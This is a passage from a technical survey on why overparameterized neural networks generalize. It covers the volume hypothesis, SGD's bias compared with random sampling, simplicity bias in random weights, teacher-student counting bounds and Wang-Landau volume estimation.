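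$$\frac{\phi}{p} = \frac{1}{B}$$

The required bias also limits how often a blind preference would make SGD fail by accident. If $\phi$ is one in a million, at most two in a million blind preferences would make SGD fail half the time, however strong those preferences are.

SGD's actual preference depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training examples. The true error of a solution depends on some of the same things, so the preference is not blind in this sense. Liu and colleagues used unlabelled training images to construct starting weights that lead SGD to bad solutions.

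Noisy labels can also bias the optimizer toward worse solutions, even when no one intends it. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a fully connected network on MNIST digits after randomizing 20% of the training labels. They compared the results with a Gaussian process, a model that approximates random sampling for very wide networks. The trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process. On a set of 50 test images, the labellings that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian process's samples but only 24.3% of the trained networks. Labellings outside this shared set therefore made up about 76% of the optimizer's results but less than 1% of the approximate random sampler's, a preference of roughly a hundred to one. Some of the gap may come from the approximation, but the result is a reason for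 caution with mislabelled data, where the bound on the share of bad solutions is also least reliable.

Mingard and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the volume differences. On clean data, the probabilities of different functions under random sampling vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, which is enough to outweigh the other influences on SGD. Random labels shrink these differences, so the other influences become visible. They compare this to evolution, where mutation and selection tend to find the RNA shapes that most gene sequences produce, simply because the search comes across those shapes first. Likewise, an optimizer that stops as soon as it fits the data may find common functions first, even if it doesn't sample evenly. This mechanism is plausible, but it works only if the volume differences are larger than the density differences, and both can grow exponentially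 with the number of weights.

If the preference is blind to accuracy, changing the optimizer's settings should change which solutions it finds but not how accurate they are on average. In the same work, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 with Adam, a common variant of SGD, raised the average error on clean MNIST labels from 1.13% to 2.67%. The preference is therefore not completely blind, though the effect is small compared with the gap between a working network and a useless one.

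Measuring $B$ itself is harder. Someone who trains 10,000 networks and finds no bad solution can conclude, with 95% confidence, that $p$ is below about 0.03%. If $\phi$ is one in a million, this still allows SGD to favour bad solutions 300-fold. The result would be reassuring in practice, but it would not show whether SGD avoided bad solutions because they occupy little volume or because the optimizer is biased against them. Distinguishing the two requires estimating the volume at the accuracy SGD reaches. Pakman and colleagues estimated volumes only within a ten-point window of test accuracy that included the peak, and with 30 training examples SGD's networks scored 17 to 27 points above that peak. Their results show that SGD was biased towards good solutions there, but not how strongly. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the set of starting points from which training leads to a given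 behaviour, which would give $p$ directly, but nobody has yet done this for a large network.

### Three different claims about SGD

Discussions of the volume hypothesis often run together three claims, which call for different evidence.

| Claim | In symbols | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| SGD is close to a random choice | $p \approx \phi$ | A clear gap from random sampling, in either direction |
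| SGD favours good solutions | $p < \phi$ | SGD doing no better than random sampling |
| SGD does not strongly favour bad solutions | $p \le B\phi$ for a modest $B$ | Frequent bad solutions where $\phi$ is tiny |

The argument from rarity needs only the claim in the last row, which follows from either of the others. Much of the literature defends the stronger claim that SGD is close to random. Yoshida and colleagues call it "increasingly evident" that SGD behaves like uniform sampling from the interpolating solutions, citing Mingard and colleagues. But Mingard and colleagues find only that the two sets of probabilities agree well on a logarithmic scale, with smaller differences that depend on the optimizer's settings. When probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude, a tenfold discrepancy is barely visible on such a scale, but it could raise a failure rate from 1% to 10%.

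Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, give evidence that SGD's choice among solutions that fit the training data is not close to random. They found that widening a network improves generalization when there are few training examples, and they trace the benefit to SGD's bias rather than to the architecture. This counts against the volume hypothesis as an explanation, because it attributes part of the generalization to the optimizer. But it isn't evidence that SGD is biased toward bad solutions, so it doesn't affect the last claim in the table.

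Below the crossover, where most interpolating solutions are bad, that last claim is not enough, and good results require a preference for good solutions.

### How the choice of measure changes the share

Any value of $\phi$ depends on a measure on the weight space, which is a rule for how much each region counts. Changing the measure changes $\phi$ and $B$ but not $p$, the probability that SGD fails. If each region counts in proportion to how often SGD ends there, then $\phi$ equals $p$, $B$ equals 1, and the claim that SGD samples in proportion to volume is true by definition. The claim is informative only if the measure is fixed without looking at the results of training.

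Ordinary volume is not always usable, because Scherlis and Belrose found regions of similar behaviour with infinite volume. In one set of handwritten digits, some pixels were never used, so the weights attached to them could take any value without changing the network's outputs. A Gaussian measure avoids this problem by counting distant points less, but the result then depends on the Gaussian's width. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and the weight vectors of its bad solutions are 5% longer than those of its good ones, with a squared length of 1,100 instead of 1,000. Doubling the variance of the Gaussian from 1 to 2 multiplies the odds in favour of bad solutions by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion.

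This difficulty does not arise for the networks of Martinetz and Martinetz, because their predictions depend only on the direction of the weight vector. A zero-centred Gaussian with the same width for every weight therefore gives the same share as the uniform measure on the sphere, whatever that width is. Most networks also add a constant, called a bias term, at each unit, and these terms generally break the equivalence.

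Proving a result for many measures at once also guards against a convenient choice of measure. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) defines volume by the distribution used to sample the weights at random. For a simplified type of network, it shows that the performance of random sampling falls to chance level as the width grows. This holds for a broad family of distributions, including the usual Gaussian and uniform ones, so no ordinary choice of measure would make good solutions common in that setting.

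The distribution of initial weights is the most natural measure for SGD, because training starts from it and an engineer chooses it before seeing any results. Whether good solutions are common under this measure depends on which functions a network computes with random weights.

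## Why random weights favour simple functions

A random draw of a network's initial weights favours some functions, because many weight settings can compute the same function and some functions have vastly more settings than others. The functions with the most settings tend to be simple. If the correct rule for a task is also simple, the share $g$ of good weight settings may be large enough for the argument from rarity to work. The argument would fail if every function were equally likely, because almost all the functions that fit a training set do badly on new data.

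### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. They used a network small enough to compare whole functions, with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions (about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$), and the network can compute almost all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

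If all the functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have appeared twice. Instead, the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the function of rank $r$ has probability

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})}$$

The most common function then accounts for about 1.1% of all draws and the hundredth most common for about 0.011%. If the law holds all the way to the rarest function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can cover only the first ten of these, so the rest is extrapolation. Changing the distribution of the weights, for example from Gaussian to uniform, barely changed the curve.

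The common functions were all simple. The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function's outputs. No algorithm can compute it, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it by how far a compression method shortens the list of 128 outputs. A function that always answers "no" compresses to almost nothing, while a random list hardly compresses at all. If $K(f)$ is the estimated complexity, a result from information theory gives

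$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on the function. Roughly, a function that came up often would have a short description, namely its place in a list of the most frequent functions. This works only if the map itself is simple to describe. The bound limits how common a complex function can be, but it does not prove that simple functions are common. The evidence for that comes from the experiment.

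### Complex functions are more numerous

A preference for simple functions can still be too weak to make a random draw likely to be simple, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. About $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$. If the probability of each function falls as $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and a randomly drawn function is about equally likely to have any complexity. If the probability falls more slowly, the function is more likely to be complex.

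Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this on the same 128 inputs with a ten-layer tanh network, in which a wider spread of initial weights weakens the preference for simple functions. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, the draws covered the range of complexities almost evenly. At 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but most draws gave complex functions.

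They then trained both versions on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training half, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test half. The network with the stronger bias toward simple functions made far fewer errors than the other on simple target functions. Both did badly on very complex targets. Wider initial weights also raised the error on MNIST digits and CIFAR10 photographs.

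Earlier evidence for the simplicity preference was limited because nobody could vary the preference much and watch the effect. This experiment varies it without changing the architecture, although it also changes where SGD starts. To check whether the volume of each function was responsible, Mingard and colleagues used random draws, together with the chance that functions of each complexity fit the data, to predict the complexity of the trained networks' functions. The predictions matched the main trends for both versions. But the calculation replaces an average of ratios with a ratio of averages, the same shortcut that weakens the theorem on the share of bad solutions.

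If the correct function has a probability of about $2^{-K}$, then $\log(1/g)$ is at most about $0.7K$, however many weights the network has. The number of examples needed then depends on the complexity of the task. Valle Pérez and colleagues give a related guarantee that does not require knowing that complexity. Let $P(S)$ be the probability that random weights fit the whole training set $S$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over training sets, the average true error $E$ of random interpolating solutions satisfies

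$$-\ln(1-E) \;\le\; \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{n-1}$$

If one weight setting in $10^{434}$ fits 10,000 examples, the average error is at most 9.6% with $\delta = 0.05$. For random labels in two classes, $P(S)$ averages $2^{-n}$, and the bound is about 50%, the error rate of guessing. For real images, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated $P(S)$ with Gaussian processes and obtained bounds that rose and fell with the measured error. To apply these bounds to trained networks, they assumed that SGD samples the interpolating solutions "close to uniformly", which is a much stronger assumption than the argument from rarity needs.

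### A small network inside a large one

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* uses strings of bits to illustrate why simple functions have more weight settings. Suppose a string of 1,000 bits describes a classifier, and the computer reading it ignores everything after the first "END" marker. A description of 20 bits, marker included, leaves 980 bits free, so one random string in $2^{20}$, or about a million, produces that classifier. A description of 500 bits appears in only one string in $2^{500}$. Every string is equally likely, but more strings begin with a given short description than with a given long one. Without this padding, each description would count only once and short ones would have no advantage.

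Unused units act as the padding in a neural network. Suppose a small network, the teacher, labels every input correctly. A wider network, the student, can copy the teacher with a few of its units and switch off the others by setting their outgoing weights to zero. The incoming weights of the unused units then have no effect, so they can take any value.

The count is easy for networks with one hidden layer and no bias terms. Let $k$ be the number of inputs, $h^*$ the number of hidden units in the teacher and $h$ the number in the student. Each weight takes one of $Q$ equally likely values, including zero. Copying the teacher fixes the $k h^*$ incoming weights of the copied units and all $h$ outgoing weights, so a random student matches the teacher with probability

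$$p \ge Q^{-(k h^* + h)}$$

Guess and check then has a true error below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of examples exceeds

$$n = \frac{\log\frac{1}{p} + 3\log\frac{2}{\delta}}{\varepsilon}$$

As an example, suppose the teacher has 10 hidden units and the student has 10,000. Both take 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, and each weight has 16 possible values. Copying the teacher into the student fixes only 17,840 of the student's 7.85 million weights. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, about 990,000 examples are enough, or about one for every eight weights. A uniform bound over all settings of the student's weights would require about 435 million examples.

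Even so, 990,000 examples is more than sixteen times the size of MNIST's training set. The guarantee is probably loose, because the count includes only one way of placing the teacher inside the student and leaves out networks that are almost as good. It also doesn't provide a way to find such a network. The estimate for $p$ is around $10^{-21,000}$, far too small for guess and check to be practical.

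In deeper networks, the number of weights that must be fixed to copy the teacher depends on how the network is parameterized. Each copied unit must have zero weights from all the unused units in the layer below, so the number of fixed weights grows with the teacher's width times the student's. If each unit has its own scaling factor, as in networks with batch normalization, setting that factor and the bias to zero switches off an unused unit entirely. The following counts are for one hidden layer when the teacher's layers have 20 units.

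| Student width | Connection weights in the layer | Fixed weights, plain network | Fixed weights, with scaling factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,020 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 20,020 | 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 200,020 | 20,400 |

Both versions can compute the same functions, but the scaling factors make the teacher's function a much larger share of the volume.

### Mislabelled examples

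A teacher that gives the correct labels cannot fit mislabelled training examples, so no copy of it interpolates the training data. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, add a second network that memorizes which training examples are mislabelled. Two further layers combine the outputs of both networks and reverse the teacher's label on those examples.

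The cost of this memory depends on how many patterns of wrong labels are possible. If a fraction $\nu$ of the $n$ labels is wrong, picking out the right pattern takes about $nH(\nu)$ bits, where

$$H(\nu) = -\nu\log_2 \nu - (1-\nu)\log_2(1-\nu)$$

Harel and colleagues prove that, for large training sets, a 14-layer network can store the pattern of wrong labels using roughly one two-valued weight for each bit needed to describe it. For 10,000 examples with 10% wrong labels, that is about 4,700 weights, not counting smaller terms that can matter at this size.

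More data does not bring the error down to its minimum, because the memory grows with the training set. A random draw contains the teacher and the memory with probability roughly $2^{-nH(\nu)}$, while a classifier with true error $E$ fits the data with probability $(1-E)^n$. The second probability is smaller only when $E$ exceeds $1 - 2^{-H(\nu)}$, which is about 28% for $\nu = 0.1$. If the mistakes are independent of the inputs, the error is close to $2\nu(1-\nu)$, or 18%, which is how often two answers disagree when each independently differs from the teacher's 10% of the time.

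The teacher has an error of 10% on these noisy labels, which is the lowest achievable. If bad solutions are those with an error more than five percentage points above this minimum, a typical interpolator is bad however large the training set is. But it disagrees with the correct labels only about 10% of the time, which is much better than guessing. Harel and colleagues call this behaviour tempered overfitting.

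Their theorem covers networks with binary weights and inputs, and it requires the number of training examples to be much larger than the square of the number of inputs. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, that means far more than 615,000 examples, while the MNIST training set has only 60,000.

### Continuous weights

When weights can be any real number, an exact copy of the teacher has zero volume, just as a point has no length. The copy contributes volume only if its weights can vary slightly without changing the function too much. Madhow and Wang (2026) proved in *Deep lifts* that this condition is sufficient for networks of any depth built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive ones unchanged.

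Madhow and Wang first extend the teacher to the student's depth. The copied weights may vary within narrow intervals around the teacher's values. The unused units must output zero, so their incoming connections from copied units must be small and their biases must be negative. All their outgoing connections are free. Multiplying the lengths of the allowed intervals gives a volume, which Madhow and Wang compare with the volume of inaccurate networks that happen to fit the data.

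For a teacher of width $w$ and depth $d$ inside a student of width $W$ and depth $D$, the error of a random interpolating solution is, with high probability, at most about

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

up to constants and logarithms. Error here means the probability that a prediction misses the correct value by more than a chosen tolerance. Each unused unit has about $w$ small connections from copied units, which is where the factor $wWD$ comes from.

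The factor $d$ comes from the teacher's sensitivity. In a deep network, a small change in one layer can grow in every later layer, so the intervals may have to shrink exponentially with depth. The bound depends on the logarithm of their length, whose magnitude then grows in proportion to $d$. Madhow and Wang call a teacher stable if its internal values stay bounded and small changes to its weights cause only proportionally small changes in its output. Some very deep teachers are stable enough that a logarithm replaces the factor $d$.

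The logarithms are not negligible. In the full formula, the factor $d = 3$ becomes about 72 for a teacher of width 10 and depth 3 in a student of depth 10, with ten inputs, all weights and inputs between $-1$ and 1, and a tolerance of 0.01. The table shows how many examples bring the bound down to 5% with the remaining constant set to 1. This understates the number needed, because the constant grows with the number of inputs.

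| Student width $W$ | Weights | Examples from $wdWD/n$ | Examples with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 million | 6 million | 145 million |
| 10,000 | 900 million | 60 million | 1.4 billion |
| 100,000 | 90 billion | 600 million | 14 billion |

Doubling the width doubles the number of examples needed but quadruples the number of weights. In this case, the guarantee therefore covers networks with more weights than examples only once the width reaches about 16,000. Doubling the depth roughly doubles both numbers, so extra depth brings no such advantage. The proof may account for part of the dependence on width, but it can't account for all of it in every setting, since random sampling does no better than chance in very wide matrix factorization models.

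Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt $m$ of the labels, which changes the rate to about $W(wD+m)d/n$. When a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound cannot fall much below that fraction times the width $W$. With a width of 1,000 and 1% of the labels wrong, that product is 10, which is useless as a bound on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1. Harel and colleagues have a much sharper result for noisy data, but it applies only to two-valued weights.

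### When the error becomes exactly zero

In the theorem of Yoshida and colleagues, each training example is an equation that the weights must satisfy. One equation usually removes one dimension from the set of solutions. Suppose the model is $y = abx$, with weights $a$ and $b$, and the correct rule is $y = 2x$. The perfect solutions form the curve $ab = 2$, which has one dimension, while the weight space has two. The theorem's threshold is one more than the difference between these dimensions, which here makes two examples. Adding a third weight, so that $y = abcx$, raises both dimensions by one and leaves the threshold at two.

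The same thing happens in deep linear networks, where the threshold is the number of weights in the teacher plus one, whatever the size of the student. In fully connected networks with curved activation functions, the threshold still depends on the student's width. With 784 inputs, a teacher of 10 hidden units and a student of 10,000, the threshold is 17,852 examples. The copy in the earlier example fixes almost exactly that many weights, but guaranteeing a 5% error there took 990,000 examples. The guarantee needs more examples because a class label carries at most one bit, whereas a real-valued output known to unlimited precision can supply a full equation.

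The theorem's main weakness is that it requires training to fit every value exactly. If the weights are only close to an exact solution, the error is small with high probability, but no longer zero. The theorem also assumes noiseless labels, a student that can match the correct rule, and inputs with a continuous distribution. The activation functions must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. This includes tanh but excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero.

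Yoshida and colleagues also found that the test losses of 2,000 small image networks trained on MNIST were consistent with the threshold. However, guess and check was too slow, so they trained the networks with Adam, whose own bias could have contributed to the agreement. A search method without gradients gave broadly similar results.

### Tasks without a small teacher

If the smallest accurate teacher is about as large as the student, these counts barely improve on the old bounds. Madhow and Wang also prove a version in which the teacher may be wrong on a small fraction of inputs. This version covers rules that jump from 0 to 1 at a boundary, which a continuous ReLU network can only approximate.

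But approximation can require a very large teacher. If all we know about a function is that its derivatives up to second order are bounded, Madhow and Wang's bound on the average error shrinks as $n^{-1/(1+p)}$, where $p$ is now the number of inputs. Halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as much data with 10 inputs, and about $10^{30}$ times as much with 100. A small colour photograph has thousands of inputs. Smoothness alone therefore cannot explain why networks learn to classify images. The correct rule must have more structure, and the architecture must be able to express that structure with few units.

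A narrow teacher is a severe restriction in a fully connected network. The teacher with 10 hidden units in the MNIST example uses only 10 weighted sums of the image's 784 pixels. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. They need to be narrow only in their number of channels, and a colour image has just three input channels, so *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* considers the assumption of a narrow teacher more reasonable for them.

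Evidence for small teachers on real tasks is mixed. ResNet50, a standard image network, loses only about 0.5% of its accuracy on ImageNet with two-bit weights and internal values. Compared with 32-bit weights, this cuts the penalty in the bound sixteenfold. But the network still has about 25 million weights, against roughly 1.3 million training images, so it is far too large for the bound to be useful. Madhow and Wang point out that other researchers have obtained informative error bounds by compressing trained networks much further. This shows that a good network can have a short description, but that description may not correspond to the narrow teachers in these theorems.

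### What counts as simple

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that infer that a network generalizes from its preference for simple functions. They know of no theorem that links generalization to the simplicity of a single function. The theorems of classical learning theory link it to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, where a class is simple if it cannot fit arbitrary labels. This guarantee applies to a small class made up entirely of complicated functions, but not to the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have only one adjustable number and can still fit arbitrary labels on suitably chosen sets of points of any size.

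The simplicity of a single function also depends on the language used to describe it, since a function with a short description in one encoding can have a long one in another. Some researchers conclude that the word "simplicity" disguises a substantive assumption about the task as a familiar rule of good method.

This objection applies fully to the claim that networks generalize because they prefer functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. It mostly does not apply to the teacher theorems, because they prove a connection to generalization and make the assumption explicit. In these theorems the architecture is the language, and a rule is simple if the architecture can express it with few units. A rule that is simple for one architecture may be complex for another. In the 2016 experiments on CIFAR10, for instance, a fully connected network fitted the same labels as a convolutional one but did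 much worse on new images.

The theorems don't explain why real tasks should have small teachers. No preference can help on every task. Averaged over all possible target functions, the simplicity-preferring networks of Mingard and colleagues do no better than a learner that picks functions at random. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider whether the world itself is simple, or whether the way people collect and organize data makes simple patterns available. They also discuss more local explanations, such as statistical regularities particular to natural images. The local explanations fit the evidence best, because Teney and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg and colleagues cite, found that the preference of ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but less suitable for tabular data.

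A preference for simple functions can also favour the wrong rule. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems which took evolution millions of years to solve are unlikely to have trivial solutions. A very simple function that fits the data may rely on a superficial feature, such as a background that happens to appear with one class. It can do well on held-out examples from the same source but fail once the network is in use. The counting argument does not rule out this failure, because the true error refers only to examples from the distribution that produced the training data.

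## Random sampling compared with SGD in experiments

The preference for simple functions exists before training starts, so it should help random sampling and SGD alike. Comparing the two on the same training data shows how much SGD adds. Guessing at random would label 30 images in ten classes correctly once in $10^{30}$ attempts on average. Random networks do better, but finding one that fits the data soon takes too long as the training set grows. Five research groups have found ways around this problem, and their results seem to conflict at first.

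### Counting functions on 100 test images

Mingard and colleagues asked whether SGD and random sampling find the same functions equally often. Nobody can compare two networks on every possible input, so they counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to a set of 100 test images. With two classes there are $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible labellings, and a large network can produce any of them while fitting the training data.

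In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They ran the training a million times from fresh random weights. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that ended with zero training error, and recorded how often each labelling came up.

Guess and check cannot fit 10,000 images, so they estimated the other set of probabilities with a Gaussian process. The output of a wide network is a sum of contributions from many hidden units. When the weights are random, such a sum has a nearly Gaussian distribution, for the same reason that the total of many dice rolls does. In an infinitely wide network, the outputs for any collection of images are jointly Gaussian, and the architecture determines the covariance between the outputs for each pair of images.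 The effect of the training data is then a matter of calculation. If $y$ is the list of training labels, written as $+1$ and $-1$, the outputs on the test images have the mean

$$\mu = K_{ES}\,K_{SS}^{-1}\,y$$

where $K_{SS}$ holds the covariances among the training images and $K_{ES}$ those between test and training images (leaving out a noise term). A similar formula gives their spread. Mingard and colleagues drew a million sets of test outputs from this distribution, took the sign of each output as its label, and counted the labellings. At no point did they draw the weights of an actual network.

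The two methods agreed closely. The average test error was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for SGD. Both samples contained the same 913 labellings, which made up 99.96% of the Gaussian process's draws and 97.70% of SGD's results. For most of these labellings, the two probabilities differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average labelling has a probability of only $10^{-30}$. The agreement became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. The methods also agreed, though less closely, on photographs of clothing, film reviews and a dataset of 301 ionosphere measurements. On the ionosphere data, the optimizer did slightly better, with an error of 4.59% against 5.41%.

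These numbers are the best evidence that SGD resembles random sampling on a training set of realistic size, but they depend on the Gaussian process approximation. The Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network, and Peleg and Hein object that it therefore does not apply to practical ones. The approximation also requires outputs close to $+1$ or $-1$ on the training images, whereas guess and check accepts any output with the right sign. For the logistic loss, Mingard and colleagues required only the right sign. That calculation cannot be done exactly, so they added a second approximation, expectation propagation, and the probabilities matched less well.

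The agreement across hundreds of labellings is also less impressive than it sounds. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a labelling is roughly a product of one probability per image. At an error of 1.61%, fewer than two images in 100 are misclassified on average. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same few images will therefore agree on most of the common labellings.

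Different methods don't always find the same functions, however, even when they are similarly accurate. Mingard and colleagues also tested the neural tangent kernel, an approximation of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69%, between the other two, but the labellings it found covered only 65.8% of SGD's results. The agreement between SGD and the Gaussian process also broke down when 20% of the training labels were random, as described earlier.

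### Guess and check with a handful of images

Chiang and colleagues avoided the approximation by sampling actual networks, which limited them to tiny training sets. *Loss landscape is all you need*, a set of slides by Chiang, Ni and colleagues on the same work, describes the design. The researchers used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. They drew each weight uniformly between $-1$ and $1$ and kept the network if it classified every training image correctly. Each task had two classes, from MNIST or CIFAR10, and between 2 and 32 training images. A random labelling of 32 images is correct about once in 4.3 billion attempts, which is close to the limit of what guess and check can do.

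Chiang and colleagues first confirmed that LeNet could fit the training images perfectly and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so a lack of bad solutions could not explain a good result. The randomly sampled networks nevertheless did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained by SGD. To explain this, the researchers proposed the volume hypothesis.

Chiang and colleagues sorted the networks into bins by training loss and compared random sampling with SGD only within each bin. Since larger weights lower the loss without changing any label, they first normalized the weights of each layer. According to the slides, SGD "would perform much much better" without the bins, because most randomly sampled networks have a higher loss.

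A low normalized loss means a large margin. If SGD tends to find solutions with large margins, and these generalize better, that tendency is part of its implicit bias. Comparing only networks in the same loss bin removes the effect of this tendency. Such a comparison is a reasonable way to test whether SGD has an advantage beyond a lower loss. But the argument from rarity uses the volume hypothesis as a claim about all interpolating solutions, and the comparison without bins is the right test of that claim.

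For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues replaced guess and check with two other methods that use no gradients. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other searches randomly near the best solution so far. Both generalized about as well as SGD. This shows that gradients aren't essential for good generalization, but a step-by-step search can have its own implicit bias. For this reason, according to the slides, these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

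### The same experiment from a different start

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 LeNet networks for each method and each way of drawing the initial weights. With initial weights between $-1$ and $1$, as in the original experiment, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on the test images, against 82.8% for random sampling. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method that scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Random sampling did no better with the new weights, because rescaling a layer of this network leaves its predictions unchanged.

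In the original experiment, random sampling therefore matched SGD when SGD had stalled, because the large initial weights made the gradients so small that SGD almost stopped once it had fitted the training images. From a standard initialization, SGD's error was 3.7%, compared with 17.2% for random sampling. The same pattern appeared for the digits 3 and 5, for two pairs of CIFAR10 classes, and with 4 or 32 training images.

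Comparing the methods within loss bins no longer helped either, because properly initialized SGD reached normalized losses so much lower than random sampling did that the two had almost no bins in common. Peleg and Hein recovered some overlap by stopping SGD after a single pass through the data. Within the shared bins, SGD still had higher average accuracy, so its lower loss does not fully explain its advantage.

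A follow-up experiment started SGD at solutions that random sampling had found. These networks had no training errors, but their logistic loss was still above zero, so SGD continued to change the weights. Across 500 such networks, average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%, and almost every network improved. Their final loss and accuracy were similar to those of networks that SGD had trained from scratch.

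This is hard to reconcile with the idea that SGD stops at the first common solution it reaches, because SGD started at a typical interpolator and moved to a better one. Peleg and Hein conclude that solutions as good as SGD's occupy a small part of the volume when there are 16 training images. If a bad solution is one with an error of more than, say, 10%, these tasks lie below the crossover described earlier, where bad solutions still make up most of the volume, and SGD did well because it favoured good ones.

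Stopping early may also affect other comparisons. Mingard and colleagues ended their main runs once the training error reached zero, which gives SGD little time to improve its margins. When they let Adagrad, a variant of SGD, continue for 64 passes with zero training error, its average test error was 1.53%, slightly below the Gaussian process's 1.61%. The extra training evidently made little difference with 10,000 images, though it made a large one with 16.

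### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein also used guess and check to separate the effects of the optimizer and the architecture. If a larger network improves the results of SGD but not those of random sampling, the improvement comes from SGD's bias. If both change in the same way, the change comes from the architecture.

SGD generalized better as the networks became wider, while random sampling generalized about equally well at every width, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest networks on CIFAR10. The networks for MNIST ranged from 269 weights to 43,746 in the full LeNet. The probability that a random draw fitted the training data did not change with width either. A fully connected network and a small residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers, gave the same result.

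Chiang and colleagues had reported that random sampling does improve with width. The disagreement comes from how the two groups normalize the loss. Chiang and colleagues divide the network's output by the product of the layers' norms. Peleg and Hein divide it by an estimate of how fast the output can change as the image changes:

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \frac{g(x)}{\max_z \lVert \nabla_x g(z) \rVert}$$

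Here $g(x)$ is the difference between the outputs for the two classes, and the maximum runs over all training and test images. The result estimates how far an image is from the boundary where the predicted class changes. The product of the norms overestimates the rate of change, and by more when the layers have higher rank, so networks of different widths in the same bin are not comparable. Within a fixed bin, randomly sampled networks become more accurate with width under the first normalization and less accurate under the second. The average accuracy of all the sampled networks, which requires no normalization, stays about the same as width increases.

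Peleg and Hein compared versions of LeNet with two to five layers and 198 to 4,753 weights. Random sampling did worse with each added layer, while SGD did worse or stayed the same. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training data by chance. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture and limit the claim to small training sets, since deep networks are known to do well with plentiful data.

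The effect of depth on typical interpolators seems to vary with the task. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) estimated volumes of solutions for a small, fully connected network that had to separate points arranged in spirals. The solutions with the most volume had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth. In the ten-class experiments of Pakman and colleagues, an extra layer sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the typical accuracy. Doubling the width of one layer raised typical accuracy by up to 2.4 points in five of six cases and made no real difference in the sixth.

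Peleg and Hein also trained their narrowest network on 400 images. It still fitted them perfectly, and it generalized well. Even a network that small therefore has weight settings that generalize well, but SGD does not find them when it trains on only a few images.

### How Wang–Landau sampling works

Guess and check works only up to a few dozen images, and with ten classes it works only on the smallest sets. Pakman and colleagues went further with an algorithm that Wang and Landau introduced in 2001 to count the states of a physical system at each energy. They restricted every weight to $+1$ or $-1$, so a network with $N$ weights has $2^N$ settings and volume can be measured by counting them. They used the algorithm to estimate $g(A,Q)$, the number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Among the settings with perfect training accuracy, the value of $Q$ with the highest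 count is the test accuracy of the typical interpolator.

An ordinary random walk through the weight settings would almost never reach one that fits the data, because such settings are so rare. The algorithm therefore makes the walk less likely to return to combinations of $A$ and $Q$ that it has already visited often.

1. Set the estimate of $g$ to 1 for every combination, and set a correction factor $f$ to $e$, about 2.718.
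2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, and measure the training accuracy $A'$ and test accuracy $Q'$ of the new setting.
3. Move to the new setting with probability

$$P = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$$

4. Multiply the estimate for the walk's current combination by $f$, and add one to its number of visits.
5. Repeat from step 2 until all combinations have had a similar number of visits, for example until the least visited has at least 80% of the average. Then reset the visits, replace $f$ by its square root, and begin again with the finer correction.

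Suppose one combination has a thousand times as many weight settings as another. At first the walk visits it far more often, which raises its estimate. By the rule in step 3, a higher estimate makes the walk less likely to return. Once the estimate is a thousand times the other's, the walk visits both combinations equally often. Even visits are therefore a sign that the estimates are proportional to the true counts. The logarithm of $f$ starts at 1 and halves each round. Pakman and colleagues stopped when it reached $2^{-17}$.

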